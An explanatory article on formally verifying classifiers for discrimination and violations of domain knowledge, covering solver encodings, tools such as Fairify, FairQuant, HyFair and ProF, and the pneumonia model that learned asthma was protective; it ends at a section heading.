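# Formal verification of machine-learning models for discriminatory and flawed decisions

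## What it means to verify a trained model against a constraint

Formal verification of a machine-learning model uses exhaustive mathematical reasoning, rather than sampling, to establish whether the model meets a precisely stated requirement, called a constraint or specification. Engineers have long applied the same methods to computer chips and operating-system kernels. A constraint states what the model must or must not do across a whole set of possible inputs, not just for the people in a file. For example, verification can settle whether a lender's model would approve some possible applicant as a man but refuse the same applicant as a woman.

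The model is usually a classifier, a function that takes facts about a person (income, age, years in a job) and returns a decision or a score. A training program produces this function by adjusting its numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels in the training data. The training data is a table of past cases in which each row holds one person's facts and a label recording the outcome (hired or not, repaid or defaulted, rearrested or not). Developers then measure the model's accuracy on test data, the rows they held back from training. Some of the facts may be protected attributes, characteristics such as race, sex or age that a decision may not lawfully or fairly depend on.

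### How an accurate model comes to discriminate

Test data usually come from the same source as training data, so a model can score well on them while repeating the source's flaws. The clearest case is a dataset whose labels are past human decisions. If those decisions were prejudiced, a model that reproduces them will still look accurate when tested against them. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort its applications, using admission files from earlier years as training data. The selectors in those years had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their bias.

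*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) measured the effect of biased scores on 1,112 applications to a master's program. The researchers treated the admissions officers' scores, from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by an average amount that they varied from 0 to 2.5 points, and trained models on the altered scores. The models' inputs excluded gender but included embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the résumés, essays, letters and transcripts. Given a random man and a random woman, a separate predictor could tell from the embeddings which was which 99.6% of the time. At the largest bias, the share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell to practically zero. Models built on the embeddings also predicted the altered scores better, and the original scores worse, than models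 restricted to 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant, so anyone who could test only against the altered scores would have picked the wrong model.

A proxy is an input, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected attribute without being one. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) found that the harm bad labels do depends on proxies. On Adult, a standard dataset about income, their model identified high-earning men 8 percentage points more often than high-earning women. When they relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners, the gap grew to 21 points, and when they relabelled all of them, it grew to 55. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, where the other inputs predict race only weakly, even the full relabelling made no significant difference.

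Under-representation in the training data is the most commonly named cause of gaps between groups. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of commercial face classifiers, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites as the prime example, found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women against 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. But they tested finished products, so attributing the gap to training data is an inference. Ceccon and colleagues tested this explanation directly by removing the disadvantaged group from the training data altogether. The gap barely changed in most of their datasets, although on Adult the gap between men and women grew from 8 points to 21. They treat the original datasets as unbiased only for comparison, and labels that were already skewed would make the result harder to interpret.

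A model can also make flawed decisions when its data contain no prejudice. Models fit the dense part of a dataset well but become unreliable where examples are few, according to *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023). For example, predicted risk may fall at the highest numbers of prior offences, where the dataset has only a handful of people. A test set drawn from the same data will include almost none of them, so the error will barely reduce the model's measured accuracy.

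Tracing a bias to its origin is harder than these cases suggest. Between 2014 and 2017 Amazon built a tool for rating résumés that marked down those containing terms such as "women's". The usual explanation is the company's past hiring. Isley and colleagues point out that fair labels could have produced the same penalty if the inputs left out something relevant to the job that correlates with gender. Their embedding model favoured women by about 0.6 points before they had added any bias.

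Verification examines the trained model itself, so it doesn't require knowing where a flaw came from. In *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) consider it an advantage that the analyst needs neither training nor evaluation data, which companies often keep private.

### From a constraint to an answer

Suppose a lender's model takes an income x, from 0 to 10, and a group g, which is 0 or 1. It computes h = max(0, x − 2g) and approves the loan if h exceeds 4. The function max(0, ·) is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and is very common in neural networks. The model is in effect a network with a single neuron.

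The analyst first states the constraint that, for every income from 0 to 10, the decision is the same with g = 0 as with g = 1. The analyst then negates it, giving the statement that the two decisions differ for some income from 0 to 10. The constraint holds exactly when no such income exists, and a program can search for one.

Then comes the encoding. The analyst writes out two copies of the model that share the same x. In the copy for group 0, h₀ = x, since income is never negative. The copy for group 1 has a bend in it, which becomes a pair of conditional statements:

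- if x − 2 > 0, then h₁ = x − 2;
- if x − 2 ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0.

The formula for a real network has one such pair for every ReLU, plus equations that connect each neuron's output to the next neuron's input. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) shows that the formula grows only in proportion to the number of neurons and connections. The formula also includes the violation, which is either h₀ > 4 and h₁ ≤ 4, or the reverse.

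This formula is small enough to solve by hand. Since h₁ never exceeds h₀, the reverse case is impossible. In the remaining case, h₀ > 4 requires x > 4 and h₁ ≤ 4 requires x ≤ 6, so every income above 4 and up to 6 produces a violation. At x = 5, an applicant from group 0 scores 5 and gets the loan, while one from group 1 scores 3 and does not. A solver would return *sat*, short for satisfiable, along with a counterexample such as x = 5.

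If the question covers only incomes from 7 to 10, a violation would need both x ≤ 6 and x ≥ 7, so the answer is *unsat*. This proves that no violation exists in that range, but the same model still treats the two groups differently at an income of 5. The third possible answer, *unknown*, means that the solver ran out of time, so a violation may or may not exist.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same convention in the field's annual competition, where each specification defines what counts as a counterexample. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing for a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The competition's older file format could not express properties that require running one network more than once, such as a comparison of two applicants.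 A new version, released in 2026, allows several networks in one specification.

Testing can find violations, often faster than a solver can, but it cannot show that there are none among the untested inputs. For example, a tester who tries the loan model on incomes of 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10 for both groups sees sixteen decisions and no discrepancy, although testing 5 as well would reveal one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) distinguishes auditing, which looks for a violation, usually by heuristics, from verification, which aims to prove that none exists within a stated domain. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) describes Fairify, a verifier for neural networks, as returning either a certificate or an instance of discrimination. The computation needed for a proof limits the size of the models that can be verified.

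### Three ways of running the search

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be true. It first treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and picks a combination of values that satisfies the logic. It then passes the chosen inequalities to an arithmetic procedure, commonly the simplex algorithm, which looks for numbers that satisfy them all. If there are none, the solver rules out that combination and picks another. With the loan model, it might start with the flat side of the bend, x ≤ 2, and h₀ > 4. No income is both at most 2 and above 4, so it discards the pair, moves to the sloping side and finds x = 5. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ such combinations, and in the worst case the solver must check very many of them.

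Mixed-integer programming replaces the logic with variables that can only be 0 or 1. For group 1, x − 2 lies between −2 and 8, and one such variable, η, encodes the bend in four inequalities: h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ x − 2, h₁ ≤ 8η, and h₁ ≤ x − 2 + 2(1 − η). Setting η = 1 forces h₁ = x − 2, and setting η = 0 forces h₁ = 0. An optimiser can then look for the worst case directly. The largest h₀ compatible with a refusal for group 1 is 6, at x = 6, which violates the constraint because it is above the threshold. For linear formulas the two approaches solve equivalent problems, so the choice between them is practical. Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware have made mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

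A program can avoid exact solving by using interval bounds. It passes a whole range of incomes through the model and computes a lower and an upper bound on the output. If both bounds are on the same side of the threshold, the decision is the same for every income in the range. If the threshold lies between them, the result is inconclusive, and the program splits the range in half and tries each half. This method is called branch and bound. The table shows some of the splits for the loan model.

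| Incomes | h when g = 0 | h when g = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 8 | inconclusive, split |
| 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 3 to 8 | inconclusive, split |
| 7.5 to 10 | 7.5 to 10 | 5.5 to 8 | approval for both: proof for this range |
| 5 to 7.5 | 5 to 7.5 | 3 to 5.5 | inconclusive, split |
| 5 to 6.25 | 5 to 6.25 | 3 to 4.25 | inconclusive, split |
| 5 to 5.625 | 5 to 5.625 | 3 to 3.625 | approval for group 0 only: every income here is a violation |

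The range from 7 to 10 needs no splitting because the bounds, 7 to 10 and 5 to 8, are both above 4. The strongest current tools refine this idea. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, computes tighter bounds than plain intervals and works through many branches in parallel on graphics processors.

How far a verifier can be trusted depends on whether it is sound and complete. A sound verifier never reports a proof when a violation exists. A complete verifier, given enough time, always reaches either a proof or a counterexample. Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, since on the range from 0 to 10 they produce neither. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives a version with splitting that is complete. It also uses "sound" more strictly, requiring every reported counterexample to be genuine. This stricter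 requirement matters for networks with curved functions, because linear arithmetic can only approximate a curve by enclosing it in boxes. For inputs between 0 and 1, for example, the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, might become "any output from 0.5 to 0.73". An *unsat* answer is still a proof under that approximation, but a *sat* answer may describe behaviour that the real network never shows.

The formula can also differ from the running program, because most encodings assume exact real numbers, while computers round. At an income of exactly 6, an applicant from group 1 scores exactly 4 and is refused, but a rounding error in the eighth decimal place could change the refusal to an approval. The competition's organisers now rerun the network on every reported counterexample. If the output misses the stated condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but Ladner and colleagues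 do not let the result overturn another tool's proof.

### Which constraint

These verification methods do not supply the constraint. Several researchers in the field think writing the specification is harder than checking a model against it, and *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* takes the same view. There are also competing ways to specify discrimination.

The loan example assumed that changing a protected attribute must never change the decision, which is only one view of what a constraint should require. The model fails that test at x = 5. A second view requires the model to respect domain knowledge, for instance that a higher income should never turn an approval into a rejection. The model passes this test. A third view concerns approval rates across a population. If incomes in both groups were spread evenly from 0 to 10, the lender would approve 60% of group 0 and 40% of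 group 1. If nobody earned between 4 and 6, equally distributed incomes would give equal rates. A fourth view requires a proof that the decision would have been the same even if some of the training labels were wrong. The opposing position to all four is that discrimination depends on context and justification, which no constraint fixed in advance can capture.

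## The view that changing a protected attribute must never change the decision

"Fairness Through Awareness" (2012), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, gave this view a formal starting point by defining individual fairness as treating similar people similarly. In the definition, the distance d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and the distance D measures how different their treatment is. A treatment can be a probability, such as a 70% chance of approval. A model M is individually fair if D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people, so two applicants who are 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.1 in their treatment.

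Someone has to supply d, the measure of how alike two applicants are, and people disagree about what it should be. Most verifiers use a strict definition that avoids this disagreement: two people are similar only if they match on every input except the protected attributes. Any two people who are similar in this sense must get the same decision.

The constraint's main attraction is that it applies to each person rather than to a group average. Suppose a lender refuses ten women whom it would have approved as men, and ten men whom it would have approved as women. If the groups are the same size and otherwise alike, their approval rates match, so comparing the rates would not detect that twenty people lost a loan because of their sex. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, give this limitation as a reason to verify individual fairness instead.

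A proof also doesn't require population statistics, because it holds for every combination of inputs in the stated ranges, however common or rare. When a model fails, the solver returns two applications that are identical except for, for example, race, and the different decisions they received. People can see what is wrong without training in statistics. Biswas and Rajan quote a developer from an earlier interview study who said that a hundred concrete examples of a problem would make it much easier to get colleagues to accept and fix it.

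The strict form has a gap, since a model that never receives the protected attribute passes automatically, whatever proxies it uses. Some critics also reject the comparison itself, because they doubt that it is meaningful to imagine changing only a person's race.

### The strict, relaxed and targeted forms

In Biswas and Rajan's version of the strict form, a model is fair if it gives the same classification to any two inputs in its domain that differ on a protected attribute but match on every unprotected one.

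The relaxed form replaces the exact match with a tolerance. Two people count as similar if each unprotected attribute i differs by no more than εᵢ, for example if their ages are within five years. The name is confusing because a looser definition of similarity makes the constraint harder to meet. A model that satisfies the relaxed form also satisfies the strict one, but a model that satisfies the strict form may not satisfy the relaxed one.

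Because of the tolerance, a rule that ignores the protected attribute can still violate the relaxed form. Suppose a lender ignores sex and approves everyone who earns at least 30,000. Its rule satisfies the strict form. But if incomes within 1,000 of each other count as similar, a woman on 29,800 and a man on 30,200 are similar people who get different decisions, so the rule violates the relaxed form. Any yes-or-no cutoff on a relaxed attribute can fail in this way. Dwork and colleagues' definition can avoid the problem because it allows the probability of approval to rise gradually with income.

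A targeted query checks the constraint for only part of the input space. For example, a developer might ask whether a model is fair to people in sales who finished high school and work more than 50 hours a week.

### Two copies of the model and every possible applicant

Most verifiers for neural networks check robustness. They start from one known input, such as a photograph, and try to prove that no small change to it changes the label. In a fairness check, both applicants are unknown, and the solver has to search for them together. The formula therefore contains two copies of the whole network, as in the loan example, with constraints linking their unprotected inputs.

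Widening the neighbourhood in a robustness check to include everyone doesn't help. The verifier would then have to prove that all inputs get the same decision, and only a useless model could pass, as Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) point out in *FairQuant*. They also merged two copies of a network into one and ran the robustness verifier α,β-CROWN on the result. It found violations within seconds, but it stopped at the first one and didn't show how much of the input space was affected. Listing every pair is also impractical, because the version of the German Credit dataset they used, with 20 attributes for assessing borrowers, allows more than 435 trillion combinations.

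Fairify was the first tool to verify this constraint for trained neural networks with an SMT solver. Its formula asks for two applicants, x and x′, and two network outputs, y and y′, such that:

- every attribute of x and x′ lies between a lower and an upper limit;
- x and x′ are equal on every unprotected attribute;
- x and x′ differ on the protected attribute;
- either y < 0 and y′ > 0, or y > 0 and y′ < 0.

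The limits came from the training data (1 to 100 for weekly working hours, for instance). These networks end in a sigmoid, which turns y into a probability that exceeds one half exactly when y exceeds zero. The last line therefore lets the solver compare signs without computing the sigmoid.

That still leaves a formula that is too hard to solve for most of the networks. Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks with between 10 and 318 neurons. Sixteen came from Kaggle, a site where data scientists share code, and the others came from earlier research. The networks used German Credit, the Adult income data, or Bank Marketing, a dataset for predicting which customers will open a term deposit. With a limit of 30 hours per network, Z3, a widely used SMT solver, reached an answer for one of the 25.

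Fairify first divides the input space into regions. It splits each attribute's range into pieces no larger than a chosen size and takes every combination of pieces, which gave 16,000 regions for Adult, 510 for Bank Marketing and 201 for German Credit. A violation in any region shows that the network is unfair, but proving it fair requires an *unsat* answer in every region. Partitioning alone did not change the results, because the full network still had to be checked for each region.

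The gain came from the second step, which removes neurons. In a small region, many ReLU neurons always output zero. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, 35 − age) is zero for everyone in a region covering ages 40 to 49, so deleting it there cannot change any decision. Fairify looks for such neurons layer by layer with interval bounds. If the bounds are too loose to show whether a neuron is always zero, Fairify sends the solver a small query about that neuron alone. Both checks are sound, meaning they never label a neuron as always zero when it isn't.

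If the solver still has no answer after 100 seconds, Fairify tries a cruder form of pruning. It runs 1,000 random inputs through the network and removes neurons that never activated and whose values were small compared with those of the active ones. This can change the network's behaviour, so a resulting proof applies only to the pruned version. Biswas and Rajan suggest deploying the pruned version instead, and measured no loss of accuracy from the pruning. The cruder pruning produced an answer in about a fifth of the cases where Fairify tried it.

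With pruning, Fairify decided 19 of the 25 networks in 30 minutes each and found violations in all 19. With an hour per network and smaller regions, it decided three of the remaining six and found violations in those too. It certified none of the 25, and for many of them it had examined only a small part of the input space. In the two sets of relaxed queries, it found violations in 21 and 22 networks. One of these queries treated people as similar whatever their marital status. A violation of such a query does not by itself show that a network uses race, since the network may be using only marital status.

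A network that fails verification overall can still be fair in some regions of its input space. For one Bank Marketing network, Fairify proved 108 regions fair, found violations in 27 and left four undecided. A developer could use these results to decide where to add training data or which cases to send to a human.

Libra, which Caterina Urban and colleagues published in 2020, uses abstract interpretation, a generalization of interval bounds that can also enclose the possible values in other simple shapes. It computes which regions of the input space may be biased, whereas Fairify searches for a pair of applicants. According to Biswas and Rajan, Libra's precision depends on the shapes the analyst chooses, it cannot handle relaxed queries, and it returns no counterexample. Kim and colleagues report that it took several hours to analyze a network with 20 hidden neurons, even on several processors.

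### Measuring how much of the input space passes

A *sat* answer doesn't show whether one combination in 435 trillion is a violation or half of them are. FairQuant was built to tell such cases apart. It returns the shares of the input space that it has proved fair, proved unfair, and left undecided.

Kim and colleagues explain the method with a small hiring network. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, years of experience from 0 to 5, and gender. The first hidden neuron computes 2 × score + 1.2 × years, plus 0.5 for a man. The second computes −0.2 × score + 0.4 × years, plus 0.7 for a man. Both are ReLUs, and the network recommends hiring if 0.2 × the first neuron's output − the second's exceeds zero. A woman with a score of 1 and three years of experience gets 0.2 × 5.6 − 1.0 = 0.12, so the network recommends hiring her. A man with the same score and experience gets 0.2 × 6.1 −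 1.7 = −0.48, so it does not recommend hiring him.

FairQuant sends two sets of inputs through the network, one for women and one for men, and compares the resulting output ranges. Over the whole input space, the output runs from −0.2 to 2.64 for women and from −0.8 to 2.37 for men. Both ranges include zero, so the result is undecided and FairQuant splits the space. It splits on the input with the most influence on the output, here the interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the ranges are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men, so everyone is hired. That region holds 12 of the 30 possible pairs, so FairQuant adds 40% to the certified share. A score of 3 adds another 20%. Checking the remaining pairs by hand gives six violations, all at scores of 1 or 2.

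Kim and colleagues ran FairQuant on Fairify's 25 networks and on seven larger ones that they trained on the COMPAS reoffending data.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Networks | Share certified fair | Share undecided | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing, age | 8 | 84% to 96% | 4% to 16% | 71 seconds |
| German Credit, age | 5 | 33% to 99.8% | 0.2% to 67% | 32 seconds |
| Adult, gender | 12 | 19% to 91% | 9% to 81% | 8 minutes |
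| COMPAS, race | 7 | 97% to 98% | 0% | 101 seconds |

FairQuant found violations in all 32 networks, including the three that Fairify had not resolved after an hour. On one of those three, a German Credit network, Fairify found nothing in 30 minutes. FairQuant found nine violations in the same network and certified 99.8% of the input space in 1.24 seconds.

FairQuant's shares measure combinations of inputs rather than people. Every combination has the same weight, so a region where few real applicants fall counts as much as a region of the same size where most do. Kim and colleagues say that the method could use a realistic distribution instead, although it would then lose the advantage of needing no population statistics.

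The input space for the COMPAS networks apparently held only 625 pairs, because dividing the number of violations by their share of the space gives 625 for each network. A short script could have checked the pairs one at a time. The COMPAS results look like the strongest in the table, but they mainly show that FairQuant can handle large networks, with up to 10,000 neurons. The Adult networks are a better guide to how it handles a large input space, and on one of them it left 81% undecided.

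CertiFair, a 2023 verifier by Haitham Khedr and Yasser Shoukry, also covers the whole input space but certifies a different definition of individual fairness.

### How serious is a violation?

Verifiers can produce more counterexamples than anyone could read, and their number doesn't show how serious the discrimination is. FairQuant recorded 71,012 counterexamples on one Adult network. It records at most one for each small region and then stops dividing that region, so the total depends partly on how finely it divides the input space. A pair with scores of 0.49 and 0.51, on either side of the threshold, counts the same as a pair with scores of 0.05 and 0.95. The certified share partly addresses this objection by showing how far the problem could extend.

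*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, the paper that introduced the tool HyFair in December 2025, defines a measure called k-discrimination, which is meant to grade the severity of violations. To find k for an applicant, one keeps the unprotected attributes fixed, runs the model with every possible combination of protected attributes, and sorts the resulting scores into bands 0.05 wide. k is the number of bands that contain at least one score. There are twenty bands between 0 and 1, so k can reach 20 if the protected attributes have enough values. An applicant with a k of 19 could receive almost any score, depending only on their protected attributes.

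This measures arbitrariness better than it measures harm. A model that scored every woman 0.05 and every man 0.95 would have a k of only 2. So would a model that scored every woman 0.249 and every man 0.251, because those scores fall on either side of a band's edge.

Computing the largest k exactly would take a copy of the network for each protected value, which soon requires too much computation. HyFair therefore starts with two copies, encoding them as a mixed-integer program to find the largest difference between their scores. If the maximum is 0.05 or less, the network passes. Otherwise, the pair found by the solver becomes the starting point for a randomized search for inputs with a higher k. The best version of the search used simulated annealing, which always moves to a better candidate and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. When the search stalls, HyFair uses the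 solver to find a new starting point.

The researchers compared HyFair's solver stage with Fairify on 20 of Fairify's networks, 12 trained on Adult and eight on Bank Marketing. HyFair found more violations in 17 of them and found its first one sooner in 18. On AC2, an Adult network with 121 neurons, HyFair averaged 18.6 violations and took 2.7 seconds to find the first, while Fairify averaged 0.6 and took 75.2 seconds. The highest k averaged 17.8 for HyFair and 8.7 for Fairify. The researchers found that Z3's counterexamples tended to cluster in one part of the input space, while the mixed-integer solver's were spread out and often lay near the edge of a safe region. Part of the gap may also arise because HyFair counts any score change above 0.05 as a violation, even if the decision stays the same.

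Four hours of annealing on AC2 then produced an average of 2,245 violations. Fewer than four reached the maximum k of 19, so a developer with little time could start with those. The results also confirm that the number of violations is a poor guide to their severity. One Bank Marketing network had 1,605 violations and a maximum k of 6, while another had 726 but a maximum of 9.

HyFair's certificates are less convincing than its searches. The paper treats two Bank Marketing networks, BM4 and BM7, as certified and leaves them out of the search. Yet its comparison lists violations that Fairify found in both, and BM7's scores fell into about five bands, which also breaks HyFair's rule. For both networks, it is safer to say that certification found no violations in the time allowed. The paper states that certification depends on the time limit and the starting point. It also acknowledges that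 some of the generated applicants are unrealistic, although a few hand-written rules remove cases such as a woman recorded as a husband.

In the last stage, HyFair looks for what the worst cases have in common. It samples 5,000 inputs around them, labels the top 5% by k, and trains a decision tree to separate those from the rest. For AC2, one rule picked out people who were not in an ordinary civilian marriage, worked 40 to 64 hours a week and had capital gains of at most 11,000. The rule also included conditions on employer and country of birth. Inputs that satisfied AC2's rules had an average k of 11.7, compared with 2.5 for inputs altered to break them.

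Developers can use these rules as guardrails, so that the model returns no answer when an applicant matches one. They can also retrain the model on the violations. The researchers tried both methods on AC2.

| Version of AC2 | Violations found | Share of searched inputs | Maximum k | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,245 | 88% | 19.0 | 83.2% |
| With guardrails | 955 | 38% | 18.2 | 83.2% |
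| Retrained | 1,244 | 49% | 20.0 | 82.3% |
| Retrained, with guardrails | 836 | 38% | 19.5 | 82.3% |

Retraining removed almost half of the violations but made the worst one slightly worse, and the same thing happened on several other networks. On one Adult network, AC8, it raised the number of violations from 2,072 to 3,089. Guardrails lowered the maximum k more reliably, but they leave a group of applicants without an automated decision. Someone has to decide those cases another way.

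### Repairing a model with a proof

Retraining a network on examples does not guarantee fairness even for those examples. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) describe a method, ProF, that does provide this guarantee. It starts with 100 records from the training data. For each record, it changes the network until the person described provably gets the same decision whatever the value of their protected attribute.

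ProF works in two steps. The first applies to every layer except the last. It uses interval bounds to enclose the values that those layers can produce for a set of similar people, and shrinks the enclosures over 200 rounds of training, so that the final layer receives more similar inputs for the people in each set. A second training objective, computed on up to 500 ordinary records, preserves accuracy. This step reduces the differences within each set but does not provide a proof.

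The second step uses a mixed-integer program to search for the smallest change to the final layer's weights that puts each enclosure entirely on one side of the decision threshold. Tighter enclosures allow smaller changes, which do less damage to the network's accuracy. In an example from the paper, two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, feed an output of 1 − 0.1(h₁ + h₂), and the decision is positive if the output is at least zero. Interval bounds allow each neuron to reach 14, so their sum could be 28, and a guarantee would require cutting the weight from 0.1 to 1/28, or about 0.036. But the two neurons depend on the same inputs and never add up to more than 16. ProF's linear bounds account for that dependence and limit the sum to 19.6, so a weight of 0.051 is enough.

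Ma and colleagues tested ProF on networks from the Fairify and FairQuant studies, in nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Before repair, an average of 9.2% of the 100 records had a similar person who got a different decision. After repair, no records did in any of the nine combinations, while the best competing method left 2.8%. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and a repair took 18 seconds. The hardest case was age in the COMPAS data, where 42% of the records had such a mismatch before repair and accuracy fell from 73.9% to 70.3%.

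The proof covers only those 100 records and the people similar to them. Outside that set, the evidence comes from testing. The average share of people with a violation fell from 10.6% to 0.4% across the full datasets, and from 4.8% to 0.3% among 100,000 random inputs. Four tools designed to find violations still found some, on average between 5% and 16% as many as before. ProF also handled pairs of protected attributes, such as race and age, with a loss of 2.9 points of accuracy.

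The constraint requires consistent decisions but does not determine which decision is correct. For each record, the program chooses whichever side of the threshold needs the smaller change to the weights. If a model approved a man and refused an otherwise identical woman, refusing both would count as a successful repair.

### Training a model to be fair from the start

In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) propose a method to make verification after training unnecessary. It starts with an untrained network that is already fair and tries to preserve that fairness at every training step.

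A fair starting network is easy to find. A network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same output, but it can hardly learn, so Zhang and Sun use tiny random weights and check the network with Fairify. Fairify certified the starting networks for all six of their datasets, in between 2 and 38 minutes, but could not certify any of the 25 trained networks. The starting networks were between 56% and 76% accurate.

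Training then adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the output would change with that weight. Zhang and Sun argue that an adjustment keeps a fair network fair if the gradient is the same for every value of the protected attribute, or if the gradients for the different values add up to zero. To achieve this, they randomize the protected attribute during training. With |S| possible values, the algorithm keeps the recorded value with probability p = e^γ / (e^γ + |S| − 1) and otherwise replaces it with another at random. For two groups and γ = 0, p is one half, and the value given to the network carries no information about the person. The method solves for a γ that makes the relevant gradients cancel on average.

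The guarantee holds only on average. The central theorem states that the updated network is *expected* to be fair, and its proof relies on approximations that hold for small updates. The paper presents this result as a guarantee, but a training run uses a finite sample, in which the gradients will not cancel exactly. Zhang and Sun show that the chance of a neuron's value drifting by more than τ is at most σ²/(δτ²), where σ² is the variance and δ the number of samples. Doubling the sample halves this bound, but no finite sample brings it to zero. The strict constraint allows no drift, since a tiny weight on sex is enough to flip the decision for an applicant at the threshold.

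Zhang and Sun report that their trained networks were accurate and fair in tests, and that training required much less computation than with methods that run a verifier throughout. A developer who wanted a proof about the finished network would still have to verify it after training.

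## The view that a model must obey what is already known about its domain

A model can treat people who differ only in race or sex the same way and still make bad decisions. If it predicted a lower risk of reoffending for people with more prior offences, and applied the same rule to everyone, it would satisfy the strict form of individual fairness. Researchers who take a second view therefore check models against what experts already know. For example, a more advanced cancer does not improve a patient's chances of survival, and falling further behind on bills does not make a borrower safer. These researchers regard a model that contradicts such knowledge as flawed, however well it scores on test data.

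Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, show that a model can score well and still contradict what is known about its domain. They trained a model on 68,345 prostate cancer patients to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment. It used boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of small decision trees, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Its AUC was 0.77, meaning it ranked a random survivor above a random non-survivor 77% of the time. But its average predicted chance of survival did not fall steadily as tumour stage rose, and sometimes moved erratically. Some of the irregularities were in ranges with plenty of patients, so sparse data cannot be the whole explanation.

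The researchers then surveyed five clinicians, turned the majority's answers into nine rules, and retrained the model to obey them. Its AUC was still 0.77. They attribute the original behaviour to underspecification, which means that a training program can produce many models that are about equally accurate but respond differently to the same feature. Choosing the one that makes medical sense therefore requires knowledge from outside the data. Vallon and colleagues looked only at averages over patients, which can hide violations for individual patients that a solver can search for.

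### Three kinds of rule

Suppose a model computes a score f(x) from a person's features x and predicts an outcome, such as default or death, when the score is above zero. Domain rules for such a model mostly take three forms:

- **Monotonicity:** if x and x′ match on every feature except m, and xₘ ≤ x′ₘ, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). One more prior offence, with all else equal, never lowers the predicted risk.
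- **Single-feature threshold:** if xⱼ > t, then f(x) ≤ 0. Above a certain value of one feature, the model never predicts the outcome.
- **Compound condition:** if xⱼ > t and xₖ < u, then f(x) ≤ 0. The model never predicts the outcome when both conditions hold.

A monotonicity rule compares two inputs, so the solver's formula generally needs two copies of the model, as in a fairness check, while threshold and compound rules need only one. Monotonicity also constrains only the direction of an effect. A model that ignores prior offences satisfies the rule, because the inequality allows the two scores to be equal.

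### The pneumonia model that learned asthma was protective

The best-known flaw of this kind dates from the mid-1990s, and Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A research project was comparing ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, and according to one of them, a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

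Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals had usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatics home. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too, and they knew several ways to correct it. They still chose logistic regression for use on patients, because nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned.

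Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used an additive model, which makes its prediction by summing one curve for each feature and terms for some pairs of features. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried on that dataset, and its asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which no one had noticed in the original project. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can repair such a model by deleting a term or redrawing its curve.

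The rule "asthma never lowers the predicted risk" is a monotonicity rule on a yes-or-no feature. If the researchers had checked it on the neural network, a solver could have returned two patients who differed only in asthma, with a lower predicted risk for the asthmatic. Accuracy on test data could not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatics in that data had also received intensive care.

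But the counterexample would not have explained the pattern, because none of the 46 features recorded the care patients received in hospital. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), reports that the researchers learned the likely reason by asking doctors. That explanation suggested which other conditions to check. A solver would have tested only the rules somebody had thought to write down, and a rule about asthma would not have caught the effect of chest pain.

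The rule also would not have supplied the right answer for asthmatics. Estimating their risk without intensive care would require data on patients who did not get it, and Caruana (2017) notes that collecting such data would be unethical. Forcing the asthma term to zero may not remove the pattern, since a correlated feature such as wheezing could reproduce part of it.

Whether the pattern is a flaw depends on the decision. In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they usually get, while a hospital deciding whether to provide that care needs to know what would happen without it.

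### Checking boosted trees against four rules

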